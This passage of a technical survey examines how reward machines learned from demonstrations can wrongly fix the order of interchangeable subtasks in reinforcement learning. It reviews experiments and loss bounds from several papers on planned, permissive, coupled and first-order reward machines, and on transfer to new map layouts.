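2. For each path, list all its subsequences, meaning the path with any number of steps left out.
3. Turn each subsequence into a trace, and label it as successful, failed or incomplete according to where it ends in the existing machine.

For the bridge chain, the only successful path is wif. Its subsequences are w, i, f, wi, wf, "if" and wif, and the procedure labels wif successful and the others incomplete. Subsequences keep the original order, so they never include iwf. If the existing machine is the free-order automaton, the procedure lists both wif and iwf as successes, and the learner keeps both even if the agent stops using one. The technique therefore preserves orders the machine already accepts but cannot add one it lacks.

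It can also preserve a mistake. Suppose the demonstrators always visited the toolshed between the wood and the iron, and the machine came to require that visit. The procedure would then generate the trace wif, which omits the toolshed, and label it incomplete. This false example would count against the correct machine when a real success without the toolshed appeared.

### Prob-IRM's experiments

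Parac and colleagues tested the method in two environments. OfficeWorld is a 12 × 9 grid with three tasks. In the first, the agent fetches coffee and takes it to the office. In the second, it fetches coffee and mail in either order before going to the office. In the third, it visits locations A, B, C and D in sequence. In WaterWorld, the agent is a ball that steers among twelve moving balls of six colours. Depending on the task, it must touch red, green and blue in sequence; red, green, blue and cyan in sequence; or red before green, with blue at any point.

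Sensor confidence was 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8, where 0.8 means one detection in five is wrong. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the task with free order, where both the coffee and mail sensors were. Prob-IRM solved all six tasks at every noise level, except that its performance on the A-B-C-D task fell at 0.8 because of one difficult set of maps. It was usually slower than an agent with a correct hand-built machine but reached a similar final level. ISA did well in most tasks when the sensors were perfect and much worse when they were noisy.

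Parac and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time. They show the results as learning curves and mostly describe the differences in words.

| What they changed | Task | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples generated from earlier machines | Red, green, blue, cyan; confidence 0.8 | Weight 0.25 or 0 | Substantially faster convergence with them |
| Relearning threshold | Coffee and mail | 0 to 2 | Little effect |
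| Total penalty budget | Coffee and mail | From 100 upwards | At 100 and 200, machines too simple to solve the task reliably |
| Equal weight for each kind of trace | Coffee | On or off | Faster and more stable with it |
| Reward shaping | Coffee | On or off | Faster with it, similar final level |
| Number of locations to visit in order | Extended A-B-C-D task; confidence 0.8 | Up to 5 | High up to 3, lower at 4, sharp drop at 5 |

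Only the first row tests the generated examples. The speed-up there shows that it helps to retain what an earlier machine got right, but the task has only one valid order, so the agent could not have missed another.

Two of the six tasks leave some order free, and the coffee-and-mail task has the same structure as the iron bridge. Prob-IRM solved both at all noise levels, which is some evidence that training from scratch can cope with free orders. But the score measures only whether the agent completes the task, and an agent that always fetches coffee before mail would do so as reliably as one whose machine accepts both orders. The set-up probably helped the learner see both orders. The office experiments used sets of ten random maps, and which order is shorter varies between maps. In WaterWorld the balls move, so the agent may touch blue by accident at any time. Parac and colleagues have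 published the machines learned in each run, so one could check how many accept every valid order.

They also describe a case in which the loop never finds the complete machine. The agent must visit either A or B, and it goes left to A and right to B in alternate episodes. The total penalty is set to 10, and each transition in the machine adds 6 to the score the learner minimizes. After the first visit to A, the learner adopts a machine that rewards only A. After a visit to B, the two examples have a penalty of 5 each, so ignoring B adds less to the score than a new transition would. Once B is the more frequent example, the learner switches to a machine that rewards only B, and later it switches back. The early switches need only two or three new traces each, but the tenth machine takes seven and the hundredth about 500 million.

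Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice, partly because trained policies settle on a narrow range of runs, which stabilises the sample. This is a reasonable argument that the switching will stop. But in this example both machines reject a valid way to complete the task, so the agent ends up with a machine that is too narrow whichever one it stops on.

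## How much does an agent lose when valid orders earn no reward?

When an automaton rejects valid orders, the agent may lose nothing, take a few extra steps or fail the task. The number of rejected orders is a poor predictor of which will happen, because the outcome depends on where things are on the map and how the task gives reward.

### The loss as a gap between two best returns

Take a policy π that can remember the trace so far. Let J_V(π) be its expected return if every valid run earns the reward, and let J_A(π) be its expected return if only the runs that the automaton accepts earn it. The loss is the gap between the best achievable values:

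L = max_π J_V(π) − max_π J_A(π)

Suppose the automaton rejects some valid traces but accepts no invalid ones, so that A is a subset of V. Every run that the automaton rewards then also completes the task, at the same step or earlier, so J_A(π) ≤ J_V(π) for every policy π. If π_A is the best policy for the automaton, then J_A(π_A) is at most its true return, J_V(π_A), which is at most the best true return. The loss therefore cannot be negative. By the same argument, removing more traces from A can lower the best return from the automaton but cannot raise it.

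The agent's actual shortfall on the task, max J_V − J_V(π_A), lies between 0 and L. It can be smaller than L because the agent may complete the task by accident before the automaton gives its reward. An agent trained on the chain for wif might cross the iron on its way to the wood, and then cross the factory on its way back to the iron. The bridge is then complete, although the next event in the chain is still iron.

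The argument fails if A also contains invalid traces. The three-state machine that rewards wood and then iron, without the factory, gives a higher return than any run that builds a bridge, because the run it rewards is shorter. An agent trained on this machine collects that return without building a bridge.

In this example, the agent starts at (0, 0) on an open grid, with the iron at (2, 1), the wood at (10, 0) and the factory at (12, 0). The agent moves one cell at a time in four directions. The order iwf takes 3 + 9 + 2 = 14 steps, and wif takes 10 + 9 + 11 = 30. *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) analyses three ways to reward an agent for reaching a goal, and the loss is different under each.

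| How the task pays | Return for iwf | Return for wif | Loss if only wif counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, no discounting | −14 | −30 | 16 |
| 1 at completion, discount factor 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 1 at completion, no discounting | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a reward of 1 and no discounting, the best policy is the one most likely to reach the goal, however long it takes. The agent then loses nothing by having to follow a fixed order, as long as it can always carry that order out. If the order is wif and the wood is behind a barrier that only iron can open, the agent can't complete the order and loses the whole reward.

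When time counts and the environment is deterministic, the loss is zero exactly when the automaton accepts at least one of the fastest valid runs. If the agent can start in several places, the automaton must accept at least one of the fastest valid runs from each of them.

When two steps are interchangeable, the agent loses at most 2 × d(w, i) steps, where d(x, y) is the number of steps between two places. If s is the start, the chain for wif makes the agent take d(s, w) + d(i, f) − d(s, i) − d(w, f) extra steps, or zero if that number is negative. In the example this is 10 + 11 − 3 − 2 = 16. The bound holds because going from s to w through i takes at least as many steps as going directly, and the same is true of going from i to f through w. The loss is therefore small when the wood and the iron are close together.

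In the delivery task that Levina and colleagues use, the number of missing orders can be a poor guide to how much the agent loses. The agent carries boxes to a station one at a time. Unless other boxes lie in the way, each box after the first takes the same round trip from the station whatever its place in the order, so only the choice of the first box affects the total number of steps. With eight boxes, a fixed-order automaton accepts one of 40,320 orders, but it adds no steps if that order starts with the best box. Otherwise, it adds at most twice the distance from the start to the station. In their two-box example, the task takes 12 steps if the agent collects box 1 first and 10 if it collects box 2 first.

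### One sequence against one partial-order plan

Illanes and colleagues tested restrictions of this kind on learning agents. They gave each agent a planning model, which lists high-level actions with the facts each one requires (preconditions) and the facts it changes (effects). A planner, a program that searches such a model for a way to reach a goal, returns a sequence of actions. For delivering coffee and mail to an office, the sequence might be get coffee, get mail, deliver coffee, deliver mail. The researchers then relaxed the sequence into a partial-order plan, which here requires only that the agent get each item before delivering it, so six orders are valid.

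The agents learned options, which are small policies that each bring about one event, such as getting coffee. The experiment compared four agents:

- a Q-learning agent that ignored the plan and chose single moves;
- a hierarchical agent that could choose any option at any time;
- a partial-order agent that could choose only options that advanced the partial-order plan;
- a sequence agent that ran the options in the order of the sequence.

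Illanes and colleagues proved that the best policies available to these agents rank in the order of the list, with ties possible. The proof reuses the pruning argument, since each restriction only removes policies. It assumes that the planning model correctly predicts what each option does.

In an office grid with a penalty for every step, the final results fit this ranking as far as the paper reports them. On the last of four tasks, the Q-learning agent became optimal after 3.85 million training steps. The hierarchical agent came within about 5 steps of optimal, but its performance had not settled after 5 million training steps. The partial-order agent was typically about 10 steps from optimal, but it reached that level after only 70,000 training steps, while the hierarchical agent needed at least 1.8 million to find a policy that good. The hierarchical and partial-order agents had both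 practised their options on the three earlier tasks.

In the Minecraft-like tasks, by contrast, the sequence agent reached reasonable results after very little training, while the partial-order agent did no better than the hierarchical one. The planning model was slightly wrong in this environment because an agent carrying wood that walks across a tool bench turns the wood into a plank, even if it needs the wood for something else. When the researchers added a check on which parts of the plan were still valid, the partial-order agent improved significantly but did not learn a high-quality policy.

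An agent with more freedom can thus perform worse after a fixed amount of training. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the best available policies and assumes a correct model. One plausible reason is that the partial-order agent had to learn the best order from options that sometimes undid each other's work, while the sequence agent had no order to choose.

Partial-order plans did better in an earlier test. In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2019) turned sequences into fixed-order reward machines and partial-order plans into free-order ones, both with the ignore rule. An agent that followed a sequence soon stopped improving. An agent restricted to options that advanced the partial-order machine did significantly better in both environments, even after long training. These agents started with already trained options,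 which may explain why the extra freedom did less harm than in 2020.

### Reward machines that accept every plan

A single partial-order plan covers only one kind of bridge. Varricchione and colleagues therefore build a machine from all the partial-order plans for a goal and call it a maximally permissive reward machine. Their search for the plans works backwards from the goal:

1. Begin with two dummy steps, "start", which supplies the initial facts, and "finish", which requires the goal.
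2. Pick a precondition that no step supplies yet. Find an action that supplies it and order that action before the step that needs it.
3. If some other step would undo the fact in between, order that step either before the supplier or after the step that needs the fact.
4. When every precondition has a supplier, store the plan. Then go back and try the other suppliers and orderings.

In the bridge task, "finish" requires a bridge, which either the factory or the toolshed can supply. The factory requires wood and iron, so the search places both before it. Getting wood doesn't affect getting iron, so the search leaves those two unordered. A second plan uses the toolshed, with wood and grass. Together the two plans have four linearisations: wif, iwf, wgt and gwt (w = wood, i = iron, f = factory, g = grass, t = toolshed).

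The machine has one state for each way a linearisation can begin, plus a shared final state. It is essentially a prefix tree that stores every valid plan instead of a few demonstrations. For the bridge task, it has eight states plus the final one. An event that neither continues a plan nor achieves the goal leaves the state unchanged. The agent receives 0 for the step that reaches the goal and −1 for every other step.

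The main theorem states that, from every starting state, the best policy for all the plans is at least as good as the best policy for one partial-order plan, which is at least as good as the best policy for one sequence. The pruning argument proves this too, but for the second comparison the proof assumes that the sequence is a linearisation of the partial-order plan. Without that assumption, the comparison can fail. For example, if the grass is far away, a partial-order plan for the rope bridge can be worse than a sequence for the iron bridge.

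The proof also holds only if the broader machine rewards every run that the narrower one rewards, which the ignore rule does not guarantee. The chain for wif ignores grass, so it rewards the run wood, grass, iron, factory. A machine with a branch for each kind of bridge moves to the rope branch when it reads grass. That branch has no transition for iron or the factory, so the machine does not reward the run. Varricchione and colleagues' definition avoids this by sending the machine to its final state once the events show that the goal holds, here that the agent has a bridge. An automaton learned from events that only record visits to places has no such event, so adding a branch could stop it from rewarding a run that it used to reward.

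A second theorem shows that if the planning model is adequate for the goal, the best policy for the permissive machine is also the best policy for the task, so the agent loses nothing. A model is adequate if it can express the goal and if the fastest way to reach the goal in the environment includes all the events of some plan, in an order that the plan allows. A model that leaves out grass is not adequate for building a bridge, because on some maps the fastest way is to build a rope bridge, which requires grass.

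### Three tasks in CraftWorld

Varricchione and colleagues compared the machines on three CraftWorld tasks. In the first, the agent builds either kind of bridge. In the second, it crosses a bridge to collect gold. In the third, it collects either gold or a gem, and for the gem it must first make an axe from iron and a stick. The first two tasks each have four sequences and two partial-order plans, and the third has seven sequences and three plans.

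Each task had ten maps of 41 by 41 cells. For each map, the researchers trained one agent with the permissive machine, one with the machine for each partial-order plan, and one with the machine for each sequence. Each of the 250 agents trained for 10 million steps. An episode started in a random cell and lasted at most 1,000 steps. The agents used Q-learning with no discounting and took random actions 10% of the time. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers tested each agent from five fixed starting cells on its training map.

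In all three tasks, the agents with the permissive machine earned the highest rewards, followed by those with one partial-order plan and then those with one sequence. The curves show the median and the middle half of the results for each kind of machine. They pool all the single-plan agents, so they compare the permissive machine with a typical single plan. A single plan that happened to suit its map could do as well as the permissive machine.

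The difference between the partial-order plans and the sequences most closely matches the error of a fixed-order automaton, because the iron-bridge plan and its two sequences involve the same events. The permissive machine gains more because it also lets the agent choose between different plans, such as those using iron or grass.

The clearest figures come from one gold-or-gem map, where the fastest way to finish from the agent's starting cell was to collect the gem.

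| Machine | Steps to complete the task |
|---|---|
| All plans | 60 |
| Gem, one partial-order plan | 60 |
| Gold by rope bridge, one partial-order plan | 63 |
| Gold by iron bridge, one partial-order plan | Not completed after 10 million training steps |

None of the agents with a single sequence finished in fewer steps than the agents in the table. The rope-bridge agent took three more steps, or 5%, a small loss for a wrong plan. The iron-bridge agent never finished the task, but the size of that loss is hard to interpret because the theorems concern the best policy for each machine, and this agent may have failed to find a policy that exists. Still, a designer who picked the iron-bridge plan would have ended up with an agent that never finishes from that cell.

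The researchers chose the maps and starting cells so that different plans would be fastest from different places. On the first bridge map, for instance, the iron bridge is better from the upper half and the rope bridge from the lower half. The experiment therefore shows that the loss appears when order and choice of plan matter, but it doesn't measure how often they matter on maps not designed for this purpose.

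### From planned machines to learned ones

The pruning argument depends only on which runs a machine rewards, so it applies whether the machine comes from a planner or from demonstrations. In both cases, zero loss requires that the automaton accept a fastest valid run and that its events include whatever that run passes through.

The size of the measured gap carries over less well, for two reasons. First, a planner with a correct model orders two steps only when there is a reason to, and it accepts only valid plans. A learner can add needless orderings and accept invalid runs, and the ranking no longer holds once the automaton accepts invalid runs. Second, the experiment included every linearisation, whether or not it suited the map. Demonstrators usually try to be efficient, so the one order they show is likely to be a good one for their own map. A learned chain may therefore lose less on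 that map than the average sequence agent did, though the same order has no such advantage on a changed map.

Two later papers apply planned machines to teams of agents, and both build the machines from a single solution. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive them from one strategy that achieves the team's goal. Trapasso and Jonsson (2025), in *Concurrent Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, use one partial-order plan. They accept any plan that works because finding the best one takes too much computation. The plan also assigns each step to an agent, so the machines fix the division of labour as well as the necessary order. The pruning argument applies here too, and a team trained this way can do no better than its one solution allows.

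### Why accepting more orders slows learning

The permissive agents earned more reward in the end, but they took longer to converge in every task, most noticeably in the gold-or-gem task. Varricchione and colleagues suggest in a short summary of the work that an agent with more ways to finish has to explore more before it finds the best one.

Part of the reason is the size of the machine. Q-learning keeps a separate value for each combination of environment state, machine state and action. If the environment state is just the agent's cell and the agent has four moves, a 41 by 41 map needs 1,681 × 4 = 6,724 values for each non-final machine state. The following counts come from applying the definitions to the researchers' lists of plans.

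| Task | One sequence | One partial-order plan | All plans | All plans, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Gold | 4 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Gold or gem | 4 or 5 | 5 or 7 | 19 | 10 |

In the gold-or-gem task, the permissive agent has about 128,000 values to learn, while an agent with one sequence has at most about 34,000. The last column shows the effect of merging states in which the agent holds the same things, as in the five-state automaton for the iron bridge. Without that merging, the agent has to learn the way to the factory twice. Merging would remove almost half the states in the gold-or-gem task. Some of the slowdown therefore probably comes from how the researchers built the automaton, and a smaller one could avoid it.

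Bounds on training time also depend on the size of the machine. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) compares algorithms for such tasks and gives the number of steps they need in terms of the environment states, the actions, the machine states and the episode length. In its experiments, the proposed algorithm, when given the machine, needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer steps than the best published alternatives. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter more than a fourfold difference in machine size.

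Accepting more orders can also speed up the search for a first success, which an agent has to find by chance if it earns nothing until it finishes. For the iron bridge, the free-order automaton rewards either order, while the chain rewards only one. An agent trained with the free-order automaton then needs extra training to learn which order is faster.

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how often the agent will do the task. If the permissive agent needs a million more training steps and then saves three steps per run, as on the gold-or-gem map, it breaks even after about 333,000 runs. If it saves 16 steps per run, as in the grid example, it breaks even after 62,500. When the agent trains in a simulator and then works on a real robot, it breaks even sooner, because simulator steps are usually much cheaper. Varricchione and colleagues recommend their method when the quality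 of the final policy matters most. They also propose generating only a varied selection of the plans, partly because the full set can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

The most direct way to reduce what the agent loses is to stop learning the same thing separately for every order. In Levina and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reward machines exceeded the available memory on delivery tasks with more than five boxes. A machine that only counts the remaining boxes is much smaller, but the agent cannot learn from it directly because different stages of the task share a state, so the agent keeps overwriting what it has learned.

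Their solution, the coupled reward machine, labels each state with the subtasks that remain and splits it into one state per possible next subtask. The agent learns at two levels:

1. For each subtask, it learns one policy, such as "go to box 3", and uses it whenever that subtask comes up, whatever came before.
2. For each machine state, it keeps an estimate of the number of steps left until the goal, and corrects the estimate after each episode.
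3. When several subtasks are open, it usually chooses the one with the lowest estimate, and sometimes tries another.

With eight boxes, the agent needs nine policies, one for each box and one for the station. On a 10 by 10 grid, these policies need 3,600 values in total. A machine with a state for every subset of the boxes has at least 256 states and needs more than 100,000 values. The table of estimates still grows with the number of subsets, but it holds only one number per state.

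When an agent learns a separate policy for each subtask, the fastest way to finish one may leave it badly placed for the next. For example, a simulated running robot may reach one position at full speed and then have to turn back. Levina and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for a subtask when the whole episode takes longer than the best so far. They prove that this adjustment preserves the guarantee of an optimal policy when the agent stores its values in a table. Without it, the agents settled on worse solutions.

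The coupled-machine agent found an optimal policy for both two and eight boxes within one million steps per run. It was the only agent that learned to reach four positions in any order with the running robot. With three positions, it started more slowly than some of the other agents because it learns from its most useful experiences only after an episode ends. All of these experiments assume that a user has already specified in the machine which subtasks are free.

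## What happens when the layout changes?

Demonstrators usually take the shortest route, so the order of their steps often depends on the layout. A learner that receives only events gets the same trace whether the demonstrator collected wood first because the task requires it or because the wood was closer. This ambiguity rarely matters on the demonstrator's own map, but on another map it can leave the agent with no reward.

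### The bridge on a line

Suppose the agent builds the iron bridge on a line of cells numbered 0 to 12. It starts at cell 0, moves one cell left or right per step, and collects whatever is in a cell it enters. In training, the wood is at 2, the iron at 10 and the factory at 12. The demonstrator walks straight to the factory, which takes 12 steps and gives the trace wif. The agent must pass the wood to reach the iron, so every demonstration begins with wood, and the prefix tree for the direct route is the fixed-order chain.

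Now someone swaps the wood and the iron. Walking straight to the factory still builds a bridge in 12 steps, this time with the trace iwf, and the free-order automaton gives the reward at that point. With the chain, the result depends on the unlisted-event rule and on the iron:

- If the chain ignores unlisted events and the agent can collect iron more than once, the agent walks past the iron to the wood at 10, back to the iron at 2, and then to the factory at 12. This takes 10 + 8 + 10 = 28 steps. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the run is worth about 0.24, compared with 0.54 for the direct route.
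- If the chain ignores unlisted events and the agent can collect the iron only once, it earns nothing. It has to cross cell 2 to get to the wood, and by then the only piece of iron is gone.
- If the chain rejects unlisted events, every run fails at cell 2, and no policy can earn a reward.

In the first case, doing the two interchangeable steps in the wrong order adds twice the distance between them to the agent's path, which is the most that a wrong order can add.

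The swapped map is a bad case. If someone places the wood and the iron at random in two of the 11 cells between the start and the factory, the chain has the right order half the time and adds no steps. Otherwise it adds twice the distance between them. That distance averages four cells, so the average over all layouts is four extra steps, or a third of the direct route. Under the reject rule, the task becomes impossible in half of the layouts. A test on two or three new layouts could easily miss the problem. Similarly, a robot that finds a block missing can carry on with another step only if its automaton accepts the new order.

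### Moving the automaton and moving the policy

An agent takes a learned automaton and a learned policy to a new map. The automaton depends on events, and the policy depends on the agent's position and the automaton's state, so either can fail without the other.

Suppose that on the swapped line the agent keeps the free-order automaton and the policy it learned on the old line. It walks from cell 0 to cell 2, where the wood used to be, and collects iron. The automaton moves to the state "iron". If the agent updated its values for every machine state during training, as JIRP does, its policy for "iron" leads to the wood's old location. The agent paces back and forth around cell 2 and never reaches cell 10. It gets no reward, although its automaton is correct. Further training fixes this because the automaton still rewards building a bridge.

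With the chain, retraining the policy can teach the agent the 28-step route if the iron is still there the second time. Otherwise, the agent can learn nothing. Both failures look the same in a log of rewards. To tell them apart, one can build the bridge by hand on the new map and check whether the automaton gives the reward.

Ardon and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer in a grid with numbered, coloured checkpoints and a goal cell. In one task, the agent must visit all the yellow checkpoints in any order and then go to the goal. An ordinary reward machine has to name each checkpoint. Like the free-order automaton for the bridge, it grows exponentially, from 5 states for two yellow checkpoints to 17 for four and 65 for six. It is also too broad for a grid with more yellow checkpoints, because a machine that names only checkpoints 0 and 1 would accept a run that visits those two and skips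 the rest.

Their alternative, FORM (for "first-order reward machine"), labels transitions with conditions on the properties of objects, written in first-order logic, which can state that some object or every object has a property. The machine works as follows:

1. It keeps a buffer of all the event sets observed since it entered its current state.
2. After each step, it adds the newest set to the buffer and checks the conditions on its outgoing transitions.
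3. A condition such as "some blue checkpoint" must hold in the newest set. A condition such as "every yellow checkpoint" holds once each yellow checkpoint appears somewhere in the buffer.
4. If a condition holds, the machine moves to the next state and empties the buffer.

The machine for the yellow task has three states however many yellow checkpoints there are, and it accepts the checkpoints in any order because only the contents of the buffer matter. The policy still needs a record of which checkpoints the agent has visited, so the researchers add a yes-or-no indicator for each one to its input. The number of situations the policy must handle still doubles with every checkpoint, but the policy is a neural network and can treat similar situations alike.

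These conditions also change what a learner infers from a single order. Ardon and colleagues' learner looks for the smallest machine that fits the traces, counting states and transitions. If transitions can only name checkpoints, the chain for two checkpoints has four states and the free-order machine has five, so a learner that has seen one order has no reason to choose the free-order machine. If transitions can refer to colours, the machine that accepts every order has only three states, so the learner would choose it even if the task required checkpoint 0 before checkpoint 1. That would be the opposite error, accepting an order the task forbids, and an agent's own training tends to expose it.

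Smaller machines also take less time to learn. The times below are for the final learning step, with a limit of one hour.

| Task | Transitions name checkpoints | FORM |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Any green except number 12, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Any blue, all yellow, number 7, then the goal | Timed out | 12.8 s |

The researchers transferred the machine and policies from a grid with two yellow checkpoints to grids with four and six. The machine needed no changes. They retrained the old policy for visiting the yellow checkpoints and left the policy for going to the goal unchanged. These agents reached the optimal policy much sooner than agents that learned everything from scratch. When the researchers retrained both policies, the gain was decent with four checkpoints and marginal with six. An agent with a single policy for the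 whole machine failed on the new grids. The experiment changed only the number of checkpoints and started from a correct machine, so it shows how much of a good solution carries over, but not how much a too-narrow machine would hurt performance.

This approach works when the interchangeable steps share a property that no other object has. Wood and iron are both materials, but so is grass in CraftWorld, so a machine that required "every material" would give no reward for an iron bridge built without grass. Even for the yellow checkpoints, "visit every yellow checkpoint" and "visit checkpoints 0 and 1" give the same reward on every run in the original grid. They differ only when a third yellow checkpoint appears, so data from the first grid can't distinguish them.

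### Places that coincide

A new layout can also put two places in the same cell. Events that used to happen one after the other then happen together, and that combination may never have occurred in training. For the coffee task in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, the correct automaton has two paths to the accepting state. The agent follows one by getting coffee and later reaching the office, and the other is a direct transition for maps where the coffee machine is in the office.

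If the coffee and office events never occurred together in training, nothing would lead the learner to include the direct transition. On a map where they coincide, the agent completes the task and ends the run by stepping into the shared cell, but the automaton has only moved to the state for having coffee. If its transitions require exact event sets, it hasn't moved at all, because {coffee, office} is not {coffee}. If the run didn't end there, the agent could trigger the office event again by stepping out and back in, which would take two extra steps.

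The free-order automaton for the bridge has the same gap. If the wood and the iron share a cell, the agent's first event set is {w, i}. From the state "nothing", this set satisfies the transitions on both w and i, so the next state is ambiguous. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) gives an example of this ambiguity and removes it by having one transition exclude the other's event, as in "w and not i". But if both transitions exclude each other's event and no other transition covers the pair, the automaton stays in "nothing". If the map has no other wood or iron, the agent then never earns the reward, even though the automaton accepts both wif and iwf.

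If a coincidence counts as doing both steps, as it does in the office tasks, the automaton needs four more transitions:

- from "nothing" to "both" on {w, i};
- from "wood" to "done" on {i, f};
- from "iron" to "done" on {w, f};
- from "nothing" to "done" on {w, i, f}.

With two interchangeable steps before a final one, the automaton still has five states, but the number of paths to acceptance rises from 2 to 6. With three interchangeable steps, the number of paths rises from 6 to 26, and with five, from 120 to 1,082.

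The automaton for the coffee-and-mail task differs only in having a sixth state, for runs in which the agent breaks a decoration. The automaton for visiting A, B, C and D in order has only one accepting path, because the researchers' map generator never puts two of those locations in the same cell. If consecutive locations could share a cell, there would be eight paths, since each of the three consecutive pairs could be in the same cell or in different cells.

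### One automaton from many layouts

The obvious remedy is to learn from more than one map. ISA, the learner in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, learns a single automaton from a set of randomly generated maps, 50 for the office tasks and 100 for CraftWorld. It runs one episode on each map in turn, and a trace from any map can contradict the current automaton and trigger relearning.

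When the layout changes, an agent that always takes the shortest route will produce different orders on different maps. On the line, each random layout between the start and the factory allows one of the two orders, with equal probability. Demonstrations by such an agent on random layouts therefore reveal a false constraint as quickly as demonstrations with shuffled steps.

The ISA researchers give another reason for using many maps, which is that a single map can also make the automaton too broad. In one of their office grids, the agent can't reach the office without passing the coffee machine, so the smallest automaton that fits the runs rewards reaching the office and leaves out the coffee. The training line has the same problem, because every run that reaches the factory has passed the wood and the iron. A learner that looks for the smallest automaton would therefore reward any visit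 to the factory. A prefix tree built from the same runs instead gives the chain, which is too narrow.

The table shows the number of steps until each automaton gives the reward, on the two lines above and on a third with the factory at position 2, the wood at 10 and the iron at 12. All three automata ignore unlisted events, and the agent can collect materials more than once.

| Automaton | Training line | Wood and iron swapped | Factory first |
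|---|---|---|---|
| Free order | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Fixed order (wif) | 12 | 28 | 22 |
| Factory only | 12 | 12 | 2, with no bridge |

Only the swapped line shows the fixed order, and only the third line shows the missing materials. Random maps help because they are likely to include both kinds of layout.

ISA's results suggest that this works for small tasks. In CraftWorld's iron bridge task, where wood and iron can be collected in either order, the final automata used an average of 3.0 successful traces and 12.5 incomplete ones, and learning took 1.7 seconds. According to the researchers, the number of successful traces roughly matches the number of accepting paths, which is two for this task.

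The match is worse in the coffee-and-mail task, probably because the maps are random. The automaton needs six accepting paths to cover every coincidence, but ISA used only 3.9 successful traces on average. If the places are spread uniformly over the 108 cells, there is about a 61% chance that at least one of 50 maps has a coffee machine in the same cell as the office. The chance is the same for a coffee machine and the mail, about 37% for the mail and the office, and under 1% for all three together. Two more orders are always possible, so a set of 50 maps contains about 3.6 of the six paths on average. Many of the learned automata therefore probably lack a transition for some coincidence and would fail on a map where it occurs. The researchers acknowledge that random maps don't guarantee that the agent will see every combination of events.

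The hardest CraftWorld task, getting a gem, is more worrying. The agent needs wood, a workbench, iron, a toolshed and an axe, and it can get the iron at any point before the toolshed. That allows three orders, and the smallest correct automaton has eight states. Nine of the 20 runs hit the two-hour limit on learning. In the other 11, ISA learned the final automaton from an average of 1.2 successful traces and 115.6 incomplete ones. Since ISA needs at least one successful trace to learn an automaton, at least three quarters of these runs must have used exactly one successful trace.

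A chain of six states, one for the start and one for each of the five events, always fits a single successful trace. It also fits every incomplete trace, because it accepts only runs that complete the task. ISA returns an automaton with the fewest states that fit, so the final automata in those runs had at most six states and can't have been correct. The researchers don't discuss this, but it follows from the reported numbers. The numbers aren't enough to tell which error the automata made. The chain is the most likely candidate, since more than a hundred incomplete traces should rule out most automata that give reward too early. The runs that timed out may have been the ones that found a second order and needed a larger automaton. Either way, 100 random maps did not reliably lead to an automaton that accepts all three orders.

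### What one layout can reveal

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) identifies which differences between automata cannot be determined from runs on a single map. The learner has no access to the rewards or the machine's state. Its data come from an expert who acts optimally for an unknown reward machine. For each cell and each sequence of events, the learner is given the probability that the expert takes each action. The researchers call these probabilities the prefix tree policy. They assume the expert values some randomness as well as reward, so every action has a nonzero probability and every event sequence the map allows eventually occurs.

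The method rests on a simple inference. If the expert is in the same cell after two different event sequences and acts differently, the two sequences must have led to different machine states. From there:

1. The learner collects every such pair of sequences up to a chosen length.
2. It looks for the smallest machine that sends the two sequences in each pair to different states. It does this with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of yes-or-no constraints.
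3. It works out rewards for that machine that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

Two machines are policy-equivalent on a map if an optimal expert would behave identically under both, for every event sequence possible on that map. Shehab and colleagues prove that their method finds a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one if the sequences are long enough. A length of |S| × u² always suffices, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of machine states. They also show that no method can identify the true machine more precisely from this information, because policy-equivalent machines produce the same data.

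On the training line, all three automata in the table above are policy-equivalent. An expert following any of them walks to the factory, and no event sequence possible there distinguishes them. Even someone who knew the expert's behaviour on that map perfectly could not tell whether wood has to come before iron.

In one example, an agent patrols four rooms, A, B, C and D, in that order, on a grid of 16 cells. With event sequences of up to six steps, the solver found six machines, all of them the true machine with its states renamed. The researchers then added a hallway, H, between the rooms, which gave a grid of nine cells. The agent now needs the sequence AHBHC instead of ABC to bring the machine to its last state. With sequences of up to nine steps, the solver had to separate 241,435 pairs, up from 7,264, and it again recovered the true machine, apart from the names of its states.

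The hallway therefore changed how long the learner had to watch, but not what it could learn. The proven bound moves in the opposite direction from the observation time. With four machine states, it is 16 × 4² = 256 steps on the first map and 9 × 4² = 144 on the second, so it is a poor guide to how much observation a particular layout requires.

In another example, a robot stacks blocks into configuration a and then b. If it passes through a forbidden configuration d, it gets a small immediate reward but can never earn any more. After either success or failure, the expert has no reason to prefer any action, so it behaves the same in both states. The solver found more than 1,000 four-state machines that fit the expert's behaviour. When the researchers limited it to three states, it found only one machine, up to renaming, but that machine was smaller than the one that had produced the behaviour.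 The forbidden step was part of the task, but the expert's behaviour did not determine how the machine should treat it.

These results assume that the learner knows all of the expert's action probabilities up to the chosen length. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends them to a learner that has only demonstrations, and adds tests on a robotic arm and on data from experiments with mice.

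For the bridge, demonstrations on a well-chosen second map are more useful than extra demonstrations on the first. On the swapped line, an expert who follows the free-order automaton mostly carries on from the wood at 10 to the factory at 12, while one who follows the chain mostly turns back towards the iron at 2. A few runs there would show which automaton is right, provided that the expert is acting on the real task and not on an automaton learned from the first map.

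## How does the merge threshold trade one error for the other?

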